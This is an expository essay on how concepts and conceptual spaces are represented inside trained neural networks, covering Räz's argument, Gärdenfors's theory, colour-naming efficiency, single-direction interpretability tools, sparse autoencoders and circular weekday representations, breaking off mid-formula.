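# Studying conceptual spaces in learned models: why methods are lacking and what one would need to do

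## What a conceptual space is, and why methods for studying one are said to be missing

A conceptual space is an arrangement of concepts, in a human mind or inside a trained neural network. An artificial neural network is made of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed by training, and passes on a new list. Nobody programs concepts into the network. According to the usual account, it comes to respond to fur, eyes and horns as it learns to tell cats from cows. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, try to find out which concepts a network has learned and where it represents them. Most of their tools identify one concept at a time. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023), the philosopher Tim Räz reviewed a number of these tools and concluded that methods for studying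 the whole set of concepts were lacking.

### A layer with three units

A layer with three *units* (single neurons) computes three numbers for each input, such as (2, 1, 3). This list is an *activation vector*. The layer's *activation space* is the space of all the lists it could compute, which here is ordinary three-dimensional space with one axis per unit. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of axes, but the definitions stay the same.

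A *direction* is a line through the origin of this space. A concept may lie along a direction, and it is then more strongly present the further a vector extends that way. To measure how far the vector (2, 1, 3) extends along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), one multiplies the matching entries and adds the results, which gives 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. Units 1 and 2 share any concept on this direction, so neither unit represents it alone. Several directions span a *subspace*, a flat region through the origin, such as the plane of all vectors whose third entry is zero.

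Now suppose that the layer stores hue as an angle θ in that plane, at the point (cos θ, sin θ, 0). Red is at (1, 0, 0), yellow at (0, 1, 0), green at (−1, 0, 0) and blue at (0, −1, 0). As the hue changes, the vector moves around a circle. This circle is a *concept manifold*, the curve or surface that a concept traces as its value changes. Its *intrinsic dimension* is one, because the angle alone locates a point on it. Its *ambient dimension* is two, because the circle spans two directions. Unit 1 alone distinguishes red from green but is zero for both yellow and blue. The ring of colours, with orange between red and yellow, appears only when units 1 and 2 are plotted together.

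### Two meanings of the term

For Räz, having a concept means having certain abilities, and requires neither consciousness nor mental states. He distinguishes a concept's extension (the things that fall under it) from its meaning, which for a network includes inferential relations, for instance that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. A conceptual space is then the set of concepts in an internal representation. The classes the network has to predict and its limited capacity for representation shape this space.

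The older meaning comes from the Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, whom Räz does not cite, and who developed it in books of 2000 and 2014 as a theory of how people think. The theory starts from *quality dimensions*, which are ways in which things can be compared, such as weight, pitch, hue and sweetness. Williams, in *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces*, ties them to how people judge stimuli to be similar or different. Each dimension has its own shape. *Concept Formation* gives the examples of weight, which runs along a half-line from zero upwards, and hue, which forms a circle. Bolt, Coecke and colleagues (2017), in *Interacting Conceptual Spaces I*, explain that Gärdenfors calls dimensions integral if a value on one requires a value on the other, and separable if it does not. Hue, for example, is integral with saturation and brightness but separable from height.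 A set of integral dimensions makes up a *domain*, such as colour, and several linked domains make up a conceptual space.

Within a domain, a property is a *convex* region: if two points belong to it, so does every point on the straight line between them. If two shades both count as red, the thought goes, any shade between them should count as red too. A region also has a *prototype*, its most typical instance. Vassallo (2025), in *Shape space as a conceptual space*, gives the example of blue, which stretches from navy to sky blue around some medium shade; a language with a single word for blue and green has one broader region in the same place. Tull, Shaikh and colleagues (2023), in *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts*, allow for degrees. Their fuzzy concept assigns every point z a membership C(z) between 0 and 1, on the condition that

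C(pz + (1 − p)z′) ≥ C(z)^p · C(z′)^(1−p)

for any two points z and z′ and any weight p between 0 and 1. The prototypes are the points where C is highest. A bell curve satisfies the condition. Centre one on a hue of 30 degrees, with a standard deviation of 10, and call it orange: membership is 1 at 30 degrees, about 0.61 at 40 and 0.14 at 50. Halfway between 30 and 50 the inequality demands at least √(1 × 0.14), or 0.37, and 0.61 clears that easily. What the condition rules out is a concept that fades away along a line and then comes back.

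Users of the theory disagree about convexity. Hernández Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, grants that convex regions would follow if distance in these spaces were Euclidean (ordinary straight-line distance), but disputes the psychological evidence that it is. *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (2018) replaces convex regions with star-shaped ones, which only have to contain the straight lines from a central point to their other points. *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces* (2026), a study of chess strategies, raises the more practical difficulty of identifying suitable quality dimensions and notes that little work has applied the framework outside perception.

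Gärdenfors builds a geometry from comparisons that people make, with axes they can name. Räz starts from a trained network and whatever concepts it learned in training, and his definition does not involve distances. Gärdenfors offered his geometry as a middle level between symbols and networks, neither of which he thought explained similarity well. Looking for a conceptual space in a network is therefore slightly ironic, because it means asking whether the middle level has formed inside the lower one.

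A conceptual space can be provisionally defined as the set of concepts in an internal representation, together with the distances, regions and relations that order them. This definition takes the location from Räz and the geometry from Gärdenfors. It leaves out convexity, which is a hypothesis that may hold for some networks and fail for others. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) similarly treats concepts as regions that need not be convex or disjoint. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) goes further and interprets the regions it finds in DINO, a vision model, as Gärdenfors's convex concepts, with their extreme points as prototypes. Any such interpretation needs caution, because straight lines in activation space need not follow the concept. In the layer with three units, for example, the midpoint between red and yellow is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which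 lies inside the circle and is not a hue. Orange is on the arc, near (0.71, 0.71, 0).

### Räz's argument

His case for studying the whole runs roughly as follows.

1. Concepts in a layer compete for limited room, so the way a network represents one of them depends on which others it represents.
2. The existing ways of detecting single concepts are unreliable.
3. A layer also holds contents to which no neat human concept corresponds.
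4. Therefore the search for single concepts is not enough, and one must study the space as a whole too.

Concepts compete for room for several reasons. A classifier of animals can use fur and paws for both cats and dogs, but horns take up room too and help only with cows. Each concept is also under pressure to lose details that are irrelevant to prediction, because they lead to overfitting (the network fits the accidents of its training examples). Three units allow only three directions at right angles, so a fourth must overlap with at least one of the others, and a reading along it picks up some of that concept as well. Researchers call the storing of more concepts than there are units, on slightly overlapping directions, *superposition*. Räz cites as evidence polysemantic neurons, single units that respond to unrelated things such as cats and cars. He rightly calls this evidence indirect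 and local. Crowding would produce such neurons, but other causes might too.

Detection is unreliable for philosophical reasons as much as technical ones. Most of the tools rely on sets of example inputs, and a set of examples does not determine a single meaning. Räz remarks that where people see a plane, the network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars. His contents without a neat concept include the patterns behind adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make the network err. These patterns take up room like any other content, and some may be useful for prediction although no person would pick them out.

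Räz considers the objection that this conclusion adds nothing, because if the space is the set of concepts, anyone who has found all the concepts has found the space. He answers that the objection assumes we can detect concepts reliably and divide the representation neatly into them, and that in practice we can do neither. He wants researchers to work up from single concepts and down from the whole space at the same time, using each approach to check the other.

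That answer holds for now. Better detectors would remove part of it, and if the partition also turned out to be neat, a complete inventory would leave nothing to find under Räz's definition. The objection is weaker from the start if the definition includes geometry. "Red, yellow, green, blue" may be a complete inventory of the colour words for the ring above, but it doesn't describe the ring. Attaching a direction to each name lets one calculate the angles between them, which adds a good deal, but it doesn't show whether anything lies on the arc between red and yellow.

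### Colour naming and the information bottleneck

Räz has no map of a conceptual space in a network to show, so he borrows one from the study of colour words. It rests on the *information bottleneck*, a method that Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999 for compressing one variable while keeping as much information as possible about another. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, apply it to a speaker and a listener. The speaker has a colour in mind, though not quite sharply: her meaning m is a bell-shaped spread of probability around one of 330 colour chips, in a standard three-dimensional colour space where nearby distances track perceived difference. She utters a word w. The listener interprets it as the average of all the meanings she might have expressed with it, each weighted by its probability. An efficient vocabulary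 minimises

F = I(M;W) − β · I(W;U)

where I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. I(M;W) is the complexity of the vocabulary. Eight equally frequent meanings with a word each cost three bits, and two words that split the eight evenly cost one. I(W;U) is its accuracy, the information that the word gives about the colour U, and β sets how much accuracy is worth.

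A word carries information about the colour only through the speaker's meaning, so accuracy can never exceed complexity. When β is 1 or less, F therefore cannot fall below zero, and a vocabulary with one word for everything already achieves zero. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, a shorter account of the same work, that every chip gets its own word as β grows without limit.

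Actual languages lie close to the theoretical limit between these extremes. The data came mainly from the World Color Survey, in which native speakers of 110 languages of non-industrialised societies named the 330 chips. Data for American English came from a separate study of the same chips. The β that fits a language best averages 1.03, so accuracy counts for only slightly more than simplicity. To test whether other sensible vocabularies would do as well, Zaslavsky and colleagues rotated each language's categories round the hue circle to make 39 hypothetical variants, and 93% of the languages did better than all of their own variants. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* re-implemented the analysis separately and also found natural languages clustered along the limit.

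The fit has weaknesses. The model needs an estimate of how often speakers talk about each colour, which the team derived from the naming data and checked on languages left out of the estimate. If all colours are treated as equally frequent, the mismatch between predicted and actual naming rises from 0.18 to 0.39, where 0 means identical. The model also predicts a yellow category in the simplest vocabularies, but the main categories in those vocabularies are black, white and red.

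Räz uses the example to show that each colour depends on all the others. In a simplified case, the hues lie on a line from 0 to 12, all equally frequent, and each word covers the hues nearest its centre. The best vocabulary of two words has its boundary at 6 and its centres at 3 and 9. With three words the boundaries are at 4 and 8, and with four they are at 3, 6 and 9. Each added word moves every existing boundary.

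In the full model the boundaries are soft. The optimal probability of using word w for meaning m is

q(w|m) ∝ q(w) · exp(−β · D[m‖m̂_w])

Here q(w) is the overall frequency of the word, m̂_w is the listener's interpretation of it, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the interpretation differs from the meaning. The word probabilities for each chip must add up to 1, so adding a word lowers the probabilities of all the others. For example, if two words have probabilities of 75% and 25% for a chip, and a new word has the same weight as the second, the probabilities become 60%, 20% and 20%. This changes which meanings each word expresses, which changes the listener's interpretations and then the probabilities again, until the vocabulary settles. Every boundary therefore depends on every word, though far from the new word the exponential term is tiny and the shift may be too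 small to notice.

New categories also appear gradually. Zaslavsky and colleagues place Culina, one of the surveyed languages, just past the point at which a green category emerges. A map of the most common word for each chip shows no green category in Culina, because another word is more common for every chip, but the category is visible in the full distribution of answers. A tool that recorded only the strongest concept at each point of a layer would miss a concept like this.

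Räz applies this picture to neural networks. A naming system corresponds to a partition of the activation patterns in a hidden layer, and a colour category corresponds to a meaningful cluster of those patterns. The classes the network must predict, together with its capacity, play the role of communicative need. Changing the number of concepts changes all of them. In *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, an earlier version of the article, Räz (2022) also says that polysemantic neurons would indicate too much compression, as if two colours had been merged.

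### How far the analogy reaches

Räz himself notes two limits to the comparison with colour. Colour categories exclude one another, whereas features such as fur and paws can occur together. Colour words are also not hierarchical, unlike the representations in a deep network. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) weakens the second point somewhat, because it finds that a sequence of efficient vocabularies for animals reproduces parts of the hierarchy in animal names. But that hierarchy appears across successive vocabularies, while a single layer may have to represent animal, dog and poodle at once.

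It is also unclear why a network should compress anything. Many successful networks have far more parameters than their training data seem to require, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage of room. Räz mentions the randomness of training as another possible cause of compression. The problem affects the argument as well as the illustration, because the premise that concepts compete depends on room being scarce, and this makes it the least secure of the three premises.

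Räz says the analogy has substance only to the extent that the bottleneck drives both colour words and networks. Whether it drives networks is disputed. Tishby and his collaborators proposed that training has a fitting phase, in which a layer gains information about the right answers, followed by a longer compression phase, in which it loses information about the inputs. A 2018 study replaced the S-shaped activation function of the original experiments with the rectified linear unit, which sets negative values to zero, and found no compression phase. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes this dispute and, using different estimators, reports compression after all.

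Part of the trouble is that in common deterministic networks, the mutual information between input and layer is either infinite or constant. *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (2019) cites this theorem as evidence against the theory. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that the original experiments had measured a rounded-off substitute. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) avoided the problem by using networks that compute in coarse steps, for which the information can be calculated exactly. Both phases appeared in the output layer, but networks with many units per layer lost no information.

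Work on large language models has not settled the argument. In *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), models with 7 and 32 billion parameters go through both phases and approach optimal compression, but a model with 1 billion parameters completes only the first phase. *What do your logits know?* (2026) gives reasons for doubt: nothing guarantees that a network converges on the optimum, late layers still contain very rich information, and residual connections, which make each layer add to earlier results instead of replacing them, tend to inhibit compression.

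Experiments on colour are perhaps more telling. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play a colour-discrimination game and obtained vocabularies about as efficient as human ones. This efficiency depended crucially on the networks having to communicate in discrete symbols. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that colour terms elicited from language models also lie near the human frontier, but words are discrete symbols too. A hidden layer passes on continuous numbers, so these results lend little support to the same claim about layers. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) examines internal representations, and the clusters it derives from language models strike an even better balance than human categories do. However, it forms them with k-means, which seeks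 compact clusters, and its measure partly rewards compactness.

Even if the bottleneck theory were right, it would only explain how conceptual spaces form. Räz observes that it is unclear what we can learn from it about the space in any given network. Zaslavsky and colleagues could draw their maps because they had a fixed palette of chips, an established measure of the distance between colours, and speakers who said which word they would use. For a hidden layer, researchers have the activation vectors and can run the network on any input, but they still have to find the concepts, the relevant distances and the boundaries.

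## Why most tools study one unit or one direction at a time

The best-known tools that Räz reviewed date from 2017. With each of them, a researcher picks out one unit or direction in a layer and looks for a concept that matches it. Sparse autoencoders came later and find thousands of directions, but researchers usually interpret those one at a time too.

### Three tools from 2017

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) studies single units in image networks. It uses a collection of images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, for more than a thousand concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. A unit produces an activation for every part of an image. For each unit, Bau and colleagues marked the parts where its activation was in the top 0.5% of all its values, and compared the marked area with the area of each concept. The score is the overlap divided by the total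 area the two cover. If a unit's area is 100 pixels, the dogs take up 200, and 60 pixels belong to both, the score for "dog" is 60/240, or 0.25. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two areas of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their pixels. A unit that passed for several concepts got the label with the highest score.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are special. They took a layer of 256 units and rotated its axes at random, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer can undo it exactly, yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. They concluded that training lines some concepts up with units. But the experiment also shows a limit of network dissection. A rotation leaves every distance and angle between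 activation vectors unchanged, so it preserved whatever conceptual space the layer had. The count still fell because network dissection measures how well concepts line up with the axes, not how they lie relative to one another.

Feature visualization starts from an image of random noise and alters it step by step so that a chosen unit responds more and more strongly. *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains that without constraints this produces meaningless high-frequency patterns, related to adversarial examples, so one has to push the image towards looking natural. A single image can also mislead. One unit seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads, but a more varied set of images suggested that it detected fur, and it also responded to a spoon with a similar texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*,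 compare the assumption behind such work to the old idea in neuroscience of a cell that fires only for one's grandmother, and note that nothing guarantees that each unit matches one concept. *Feature Visualization* suggests treating a unit as one direction among many. Random directions often looked interpretable too, though less often than units did.

Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, takes a direction as its unit and lets the user choose the concept. To study stripes, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, run both through the network, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activation vectors. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the boundary. They then calculate how the network's output for a class such as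 zebra changes when an activation vector moves slightly along v:

S = ∇h · v

Here the gradient ∇h lists how fast the zebra output h rises as each unit's activation increases. If v is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the gradient for one photograph is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), then S is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. Because S is positive, more stripes would raise the zebra output for this photograph. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

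Even a random set of pictures yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with new random pictures, and accept a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. But *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows that a widely used classifier can yield a direction that diverges from the concept's own, in which case the scores may be arbitrary. According to *Explaining Explainability* (2024), concept vectors can also be inconsistent between layers, entangled with other concepts and dependent on where in the image the concept appears.

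Kim and colleagues noticed that the vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often far from orthogonal. Training a classifier to tell one concept from the other gives a direction that compares them, but this covers only two concepts at a time. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) was an early attempt to show a whole layer at once, by laying out averaged activation vectors on a grid.

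### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

TCAV presupposes that a concept has a direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turned this into a general claim about networks. If concepts 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation vector is

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

where W₁ is the direction of concept 1. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that a network represents each concept as a direction and each input as a sparse sum of such directions, sparse meaning that only a few of the strengths differ from zero. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the strengths are non-negative. The concepts themselves may depend on the input in complicated ways. Only the last step, from concepts to activation vector, has to be linear.

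The most famous evidence that models represent concepts as directions comes from word vectors, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Elhage and colleagues also give reasons to expect concepts to be represented this way. Most of a network's computation consists of weighted sums, and if a concept lies along a direction, a unit in the next layer can pick it out in a single step.

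In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) doubt that the hypothesis is precise enough to test. Researchers have already found counterexamples to the strong version, that all concepts are directions, among them circular representations of the days of the week. The weaker version, that some concepts are directions, is almost impossible to refute. Whether a representation looks linear also depends on which concept one looks for. Linear classifiers trained on a network that had learned the board game Othello were only 62 to 75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. Chris Olah, who helped develop the 2022 formulation, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that it had conflated the claim that concepts are one-dimensional with the claim that they combine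 by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He considers the second claim much deeper.

Directions alone do not explain how a layer could hold more concepts than it has units. Elhage and colleagues studied this, which they call superposition, by training a small network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

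Superposition works well only if features are usually absent, because two that occur together can be mistaken for a third. In the pentagon, neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is present with strength 1, a reading along either neighbour gives cos 72°, or 0.31, and a reading along either of the other two gives −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only the true feature. But if two features that are not neighbours occur together, their vectors add up to one that points straight at the feature between them. The readings are 0.62 for that feature and 0.19 for each of the two real ones, so the same filter removes both real features and keeps the false one.

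Larger layers have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of their toy model carries over to real networks.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If both ideas hold, every activation vector in a layer is a weighted sum of a few directions from a long, unknown list, and the task is to recover the list. Sparse coding, the exact way to do this, requires a separate optimisation for every vector. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns to find the coefficients in one pass. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the coefficients it finds may not be the best ones.

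In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, the SAE turns an activation vector x into a list of coefficients c and then rebuilds the vector from them:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

The directions f₁, f₂ and so on are the *atoms*. They are the rows of the matrix M and all have length 1. ReLU is the rectified linear unit, so an atom can be present or absent but never present in reverse, and a scale with two opposite poles, such as hot and cold, may need two atoms. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

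‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + …)

averaged over a large number of activation vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the vector and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, which charges a price α for every unit of coefficient and so drives most coefficients to zero. If the atoms could have any length, the SAE would escape the penalty by making them longer and the coefficients smaller. Some later versions drop the price and simply limit how many coefficients may differ from zero.

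The penalty affects which atoms an SAE learns. Rebuilding the vector (1, 1) from the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) takes two coefficients of 1, for a penalty of 2α. A single atom along (0.71, 0.71) takes one coefficient of 1.41, for a penalty of only 1.41α. A combination that occurs often therefore tends to get its own atom. But the objective has no term for the relations between atoms, and reordering the atoms in the dictionary would not change the loss.

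### Why the direction became the standard unit

Directions can be found with few or no labelled examples. Kim and colleagues tried TCAV with as few as 30 pictures from a search engine, and an SAE needs no labelled examples at all. SAEs also scale. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a language model with a single layer and, according to Anthropic's summary, decomposed 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. By 2024 Anthropic had trained an SAE with 13 million features. Olah guessed that at least a hundred times as many remained, since the SAE had features for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco while the model also had information about small coffee shops there.

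Language models can label millions of directions, which is far more than people could label by hand. Cunningham and colleagues adopted a procedure in which GPT-4 reads passages of text where an atom is active and writes a short description. A language model then uses the description to predict how active the atom will be in other passages. The atom's interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. On average, SAE atoms scored well above single units and random directions in the early layers, but the advantage shrank in deeper layers and almost disappeared in the final layer.

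Researchers can also add a direction to an activation vector or remove it. When Cunningham and colleagues removed an atom that responds to apostrophes, the model became less likely to continue with "s". They also made a model completing a sentence about Alice and Bob behave as if Bob were Vanessa. This required changing fewer SAE atoms than principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation in the data. Lee and colleagues describe the best-known demonstration, in which Anthropic strengthened a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model wrote more about the bridge.

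SAEs have since become common research tools. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) mentions their use in debugging deployed networks and in identifying candidate biomarkers learned by a model of epigenetic data. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) uses SAE features in place of words to find the topics of a collection of texts. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses SAEs to measure superposition, and *Position* (2025) recommends them for discovering concepts that nobody had thought to look for. This popularity is weak evidence for the hypothesis behind SAEs. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers on Google Scholar that used the hypothesis's name in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and a large share of those they classified simply assume it to justify a linear tool.

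### What a direction discards

Suppose a layer stores the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, much as the language models in Lee and colleagues' counterexample seem to. Each day is then 0.87 from the days before and after it. A tool that finds Monday's direction gives one number per day, the cosine of that day's angle from Monday. The middle column below lists these numbers, and the last column lists those along a line turned 10 degrees from Monday towards Tuesday.

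| Day | Along Monday's direction | Along a line 10 degrees away |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | −0.05 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | −0.81 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.96 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.39 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | 0.48 |

On Monday's direction, Tuesday coincides with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday. The second line separates all seven days, so a classifier with enough thresholds could identify each day from a single number. But it puts them in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. Tuesday falls between Monday and Sunday, and Thursday and Friday are 0.15 apart, while Tuesday and Wednesday are 0.80 apart.

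No other angle helps, because projecting a circle onto a line folds one half over the other. Even a line that somehow kept the days in calendar order would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends, although they are neighbours on the circle. Adding a second direction at right angles to the first recovers the circle, provided that one knows the two belong together, which a list of separately labelled directions does not show.

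### Labels and the examples behind them

Räz raises two objections from older philosophy to identifying concepts from examples. The first is Quine's indeterminacy of reference. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean rabbit, but it could also mean a stage in a rabbit's life or a set of attached rabbit parts, since all of these are present whenever a rabbit is. A similar problem arises in networks. Bau and colleagues' procedure labelled one unit "crosswalk", whereas a person had described it as "horizontal lines", and pictures of crosswalks cannot show which label is right. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest. The vector may stand for chief executives, for suits or for office clothes in general.

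The second objection is Bas van Fraassen's argument from a *bad lot*, that the best explanation on a list may still be false if the true one is not on the list. Network dissection is clearly open to this objection because it uses a fixed collection of concepts, and Bau and colleagues accept that a unit will score badly if its concept is missing from the collection. TCAV has no fixed list, because users can supply any examples, but they have to think of the concept first. Räz extends the worry to feature visualization, where the optimisation may stop at an image that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

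Räz published his article a few months before Cunningham and colleagues' paper and does not discuss SAEs, but both of his objections bear on automatic labelling. Automatic labelling weakens the second considerably, because GPT-4 can write any description in English and the list of candidates therefore has no fixed end. But the list still includes only the descriptions that the labelling model produces. Cunningham and colleagues note that such models sometimes miss patterns that depend on the previous or next word, and that their procedure did not show the labeller an atom's effect on the output. Räz also expects networks to contain patterns that people have no words for, and these are unlikely to be described adequately.

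Testing a description on new passages helps because it exposes descriptions that fitted only the first batch. "Actions performed by a subject or object", for example, scored −0.11. But two descriptions that lead to the same predictions for every passage will get the same score, however different their meanings. A good score also doesn't show that an atom stands for a single concept. Among the first five atoms that Cunningham and colleagues list for one layer, the highest-scoring description (0.57) combines the number 5 with weaker responses to personal names and some nouns. Researchers at Anthropic ran the reverse check, measuring how often a feature is active when its concept is present. They found that the labels fit only loosely and saw some evidence that several features together represent a broad topic.

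Interventions can support a label independently of the passages that suggested it, as the effect on the letter "s" does for the apostrophe label, and Räz recommends combining methods with different weaknesses. An intervention can narrow down what one direction does, but it doesn't show how that direction relates to others. Suppose an SAE has an atom along Monday's direction, with b equal to zero. Its coefficient is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and 0 for the other four days. The passages with the highest activations are all about Mondays, so the labeller writes "Monday", and removing the atom would probably make the model less likely to mention Mondays. The label is correct, but it doesn't show that the days are arranged in a ring. Bhalla and colleagues warn that anyone who inspects such directions in isolation will miss the meaning of the structure they belong to, or see a meaning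 that is not there.

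## Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts use two directions that a tool can study one at a time without losing anything. For example, a researcher can look at a place's latitude and longitude separately and combine them afterwards. The ring of weekdays can't be separated in this way. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition of concepts that can't be separated and searches language models for them.

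### Features that cannot be split

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that gives a list of numbers for every input on which it is active. A feature is reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into parts a and b in one of two ways. The parts may be statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b), as with latitude and longitude. Or the feature may be a mixture of cases that never occur together, such as dog breeds with one direction each, so that some inputs vary only along a, with b fixed at zero. If no rotation or shift achieves either split, the feature is *irreducible*.

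The two coordinates of the weekday ring depend on each other, however the axes are rotated. If the first axis points toward Monday, for example, the second coordinate must be 0 when the first is 1, and either 0.97 or −0.97 when the first is −0.22.

Real activation vectors are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replaced the strict definition with two scores. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between the feature's parts under any rotation. The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie within a thin band around a straight line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. For the ideal ring, the mixture index is 2/7 because no line passes through more than two of the seven days. For two mutually exclusive concepts on separate axes, it would be at least 1/2.

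### Rings of days and months

Nobody can test every plane in a layer, so Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to suggest candidates. Because the sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from building every point of a ring from the same two atoms, a large dictionary is likely to contain many atoms around the ring. These atoms have similar directions, so clustering the dictionary by similarity should group them. Engels and colleagues rebuilt activation vectors from one cluster at a time and inspected the results. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century appeared in order around loops. In the larger Mistral 7B, the days and months did too. Among 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, the days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th on a combination of the two scores. But Engels and colleagues had already picked these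 three by eye, and they could not say why so few other clusters had an obvious meaning.

They then set the models problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems; Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. Next, they fitted a circle to the activation vectors of the day named in the prompt, moved a vector to another day's point on that circle, and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole layer did. When they tried other angles and radii in layer 5 of Mistral, the answer followed the angle. Having rings is not enough to solve these problems, since GPT-2 has them too but solved only 8 weekday problems and 10 month problems, about what guessing would achieve.

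The model represents the seven days as points, and researchers draw the curve between them. Engels and colleagues found a hint that the model might represent the curve too. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced the effect in Llama 3.1 8B with clock times, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change outside the plane of the ring, along the direction that separates late from early, changed it by one to two hours.

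Gupta and colleagues also looked at weekdays in ordinary web text. After they subtracted the effect of the preceding words, the vectors formed seven clusters. The typical spread was 0.23 ring radii, and the spacing between neighbouring days was 0.90. They attribute the smooth steering results in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) to the use of a late layer, because steering in an early layer changed the output in steps. Weekdays may be an unfair test of continuity, because there is no day between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. For weekdays, at least, the ring seems to describe the order and spacing of seven separate points.

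### Distances along a curve

Spacing is informative only if it corresponds to something in the concept. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives conditions under which it does. The paper defines a feature as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between any two. Examples are hues, with the angle between them as the distance, and a family tree, with distances measured along its branches.

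They begin by supposing that each value z has its own vector φ(z) of length 1, and that a small change in the value makes a small change in the vector. A circular concept then has to appear as a closed loop, and a timeline as an open curve, however bent. They also suppose that for values close together, the cosine of the angle between the vectors depends only on the distance d between the values, and falls as d grows:

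cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d²), with g′(0) < 0

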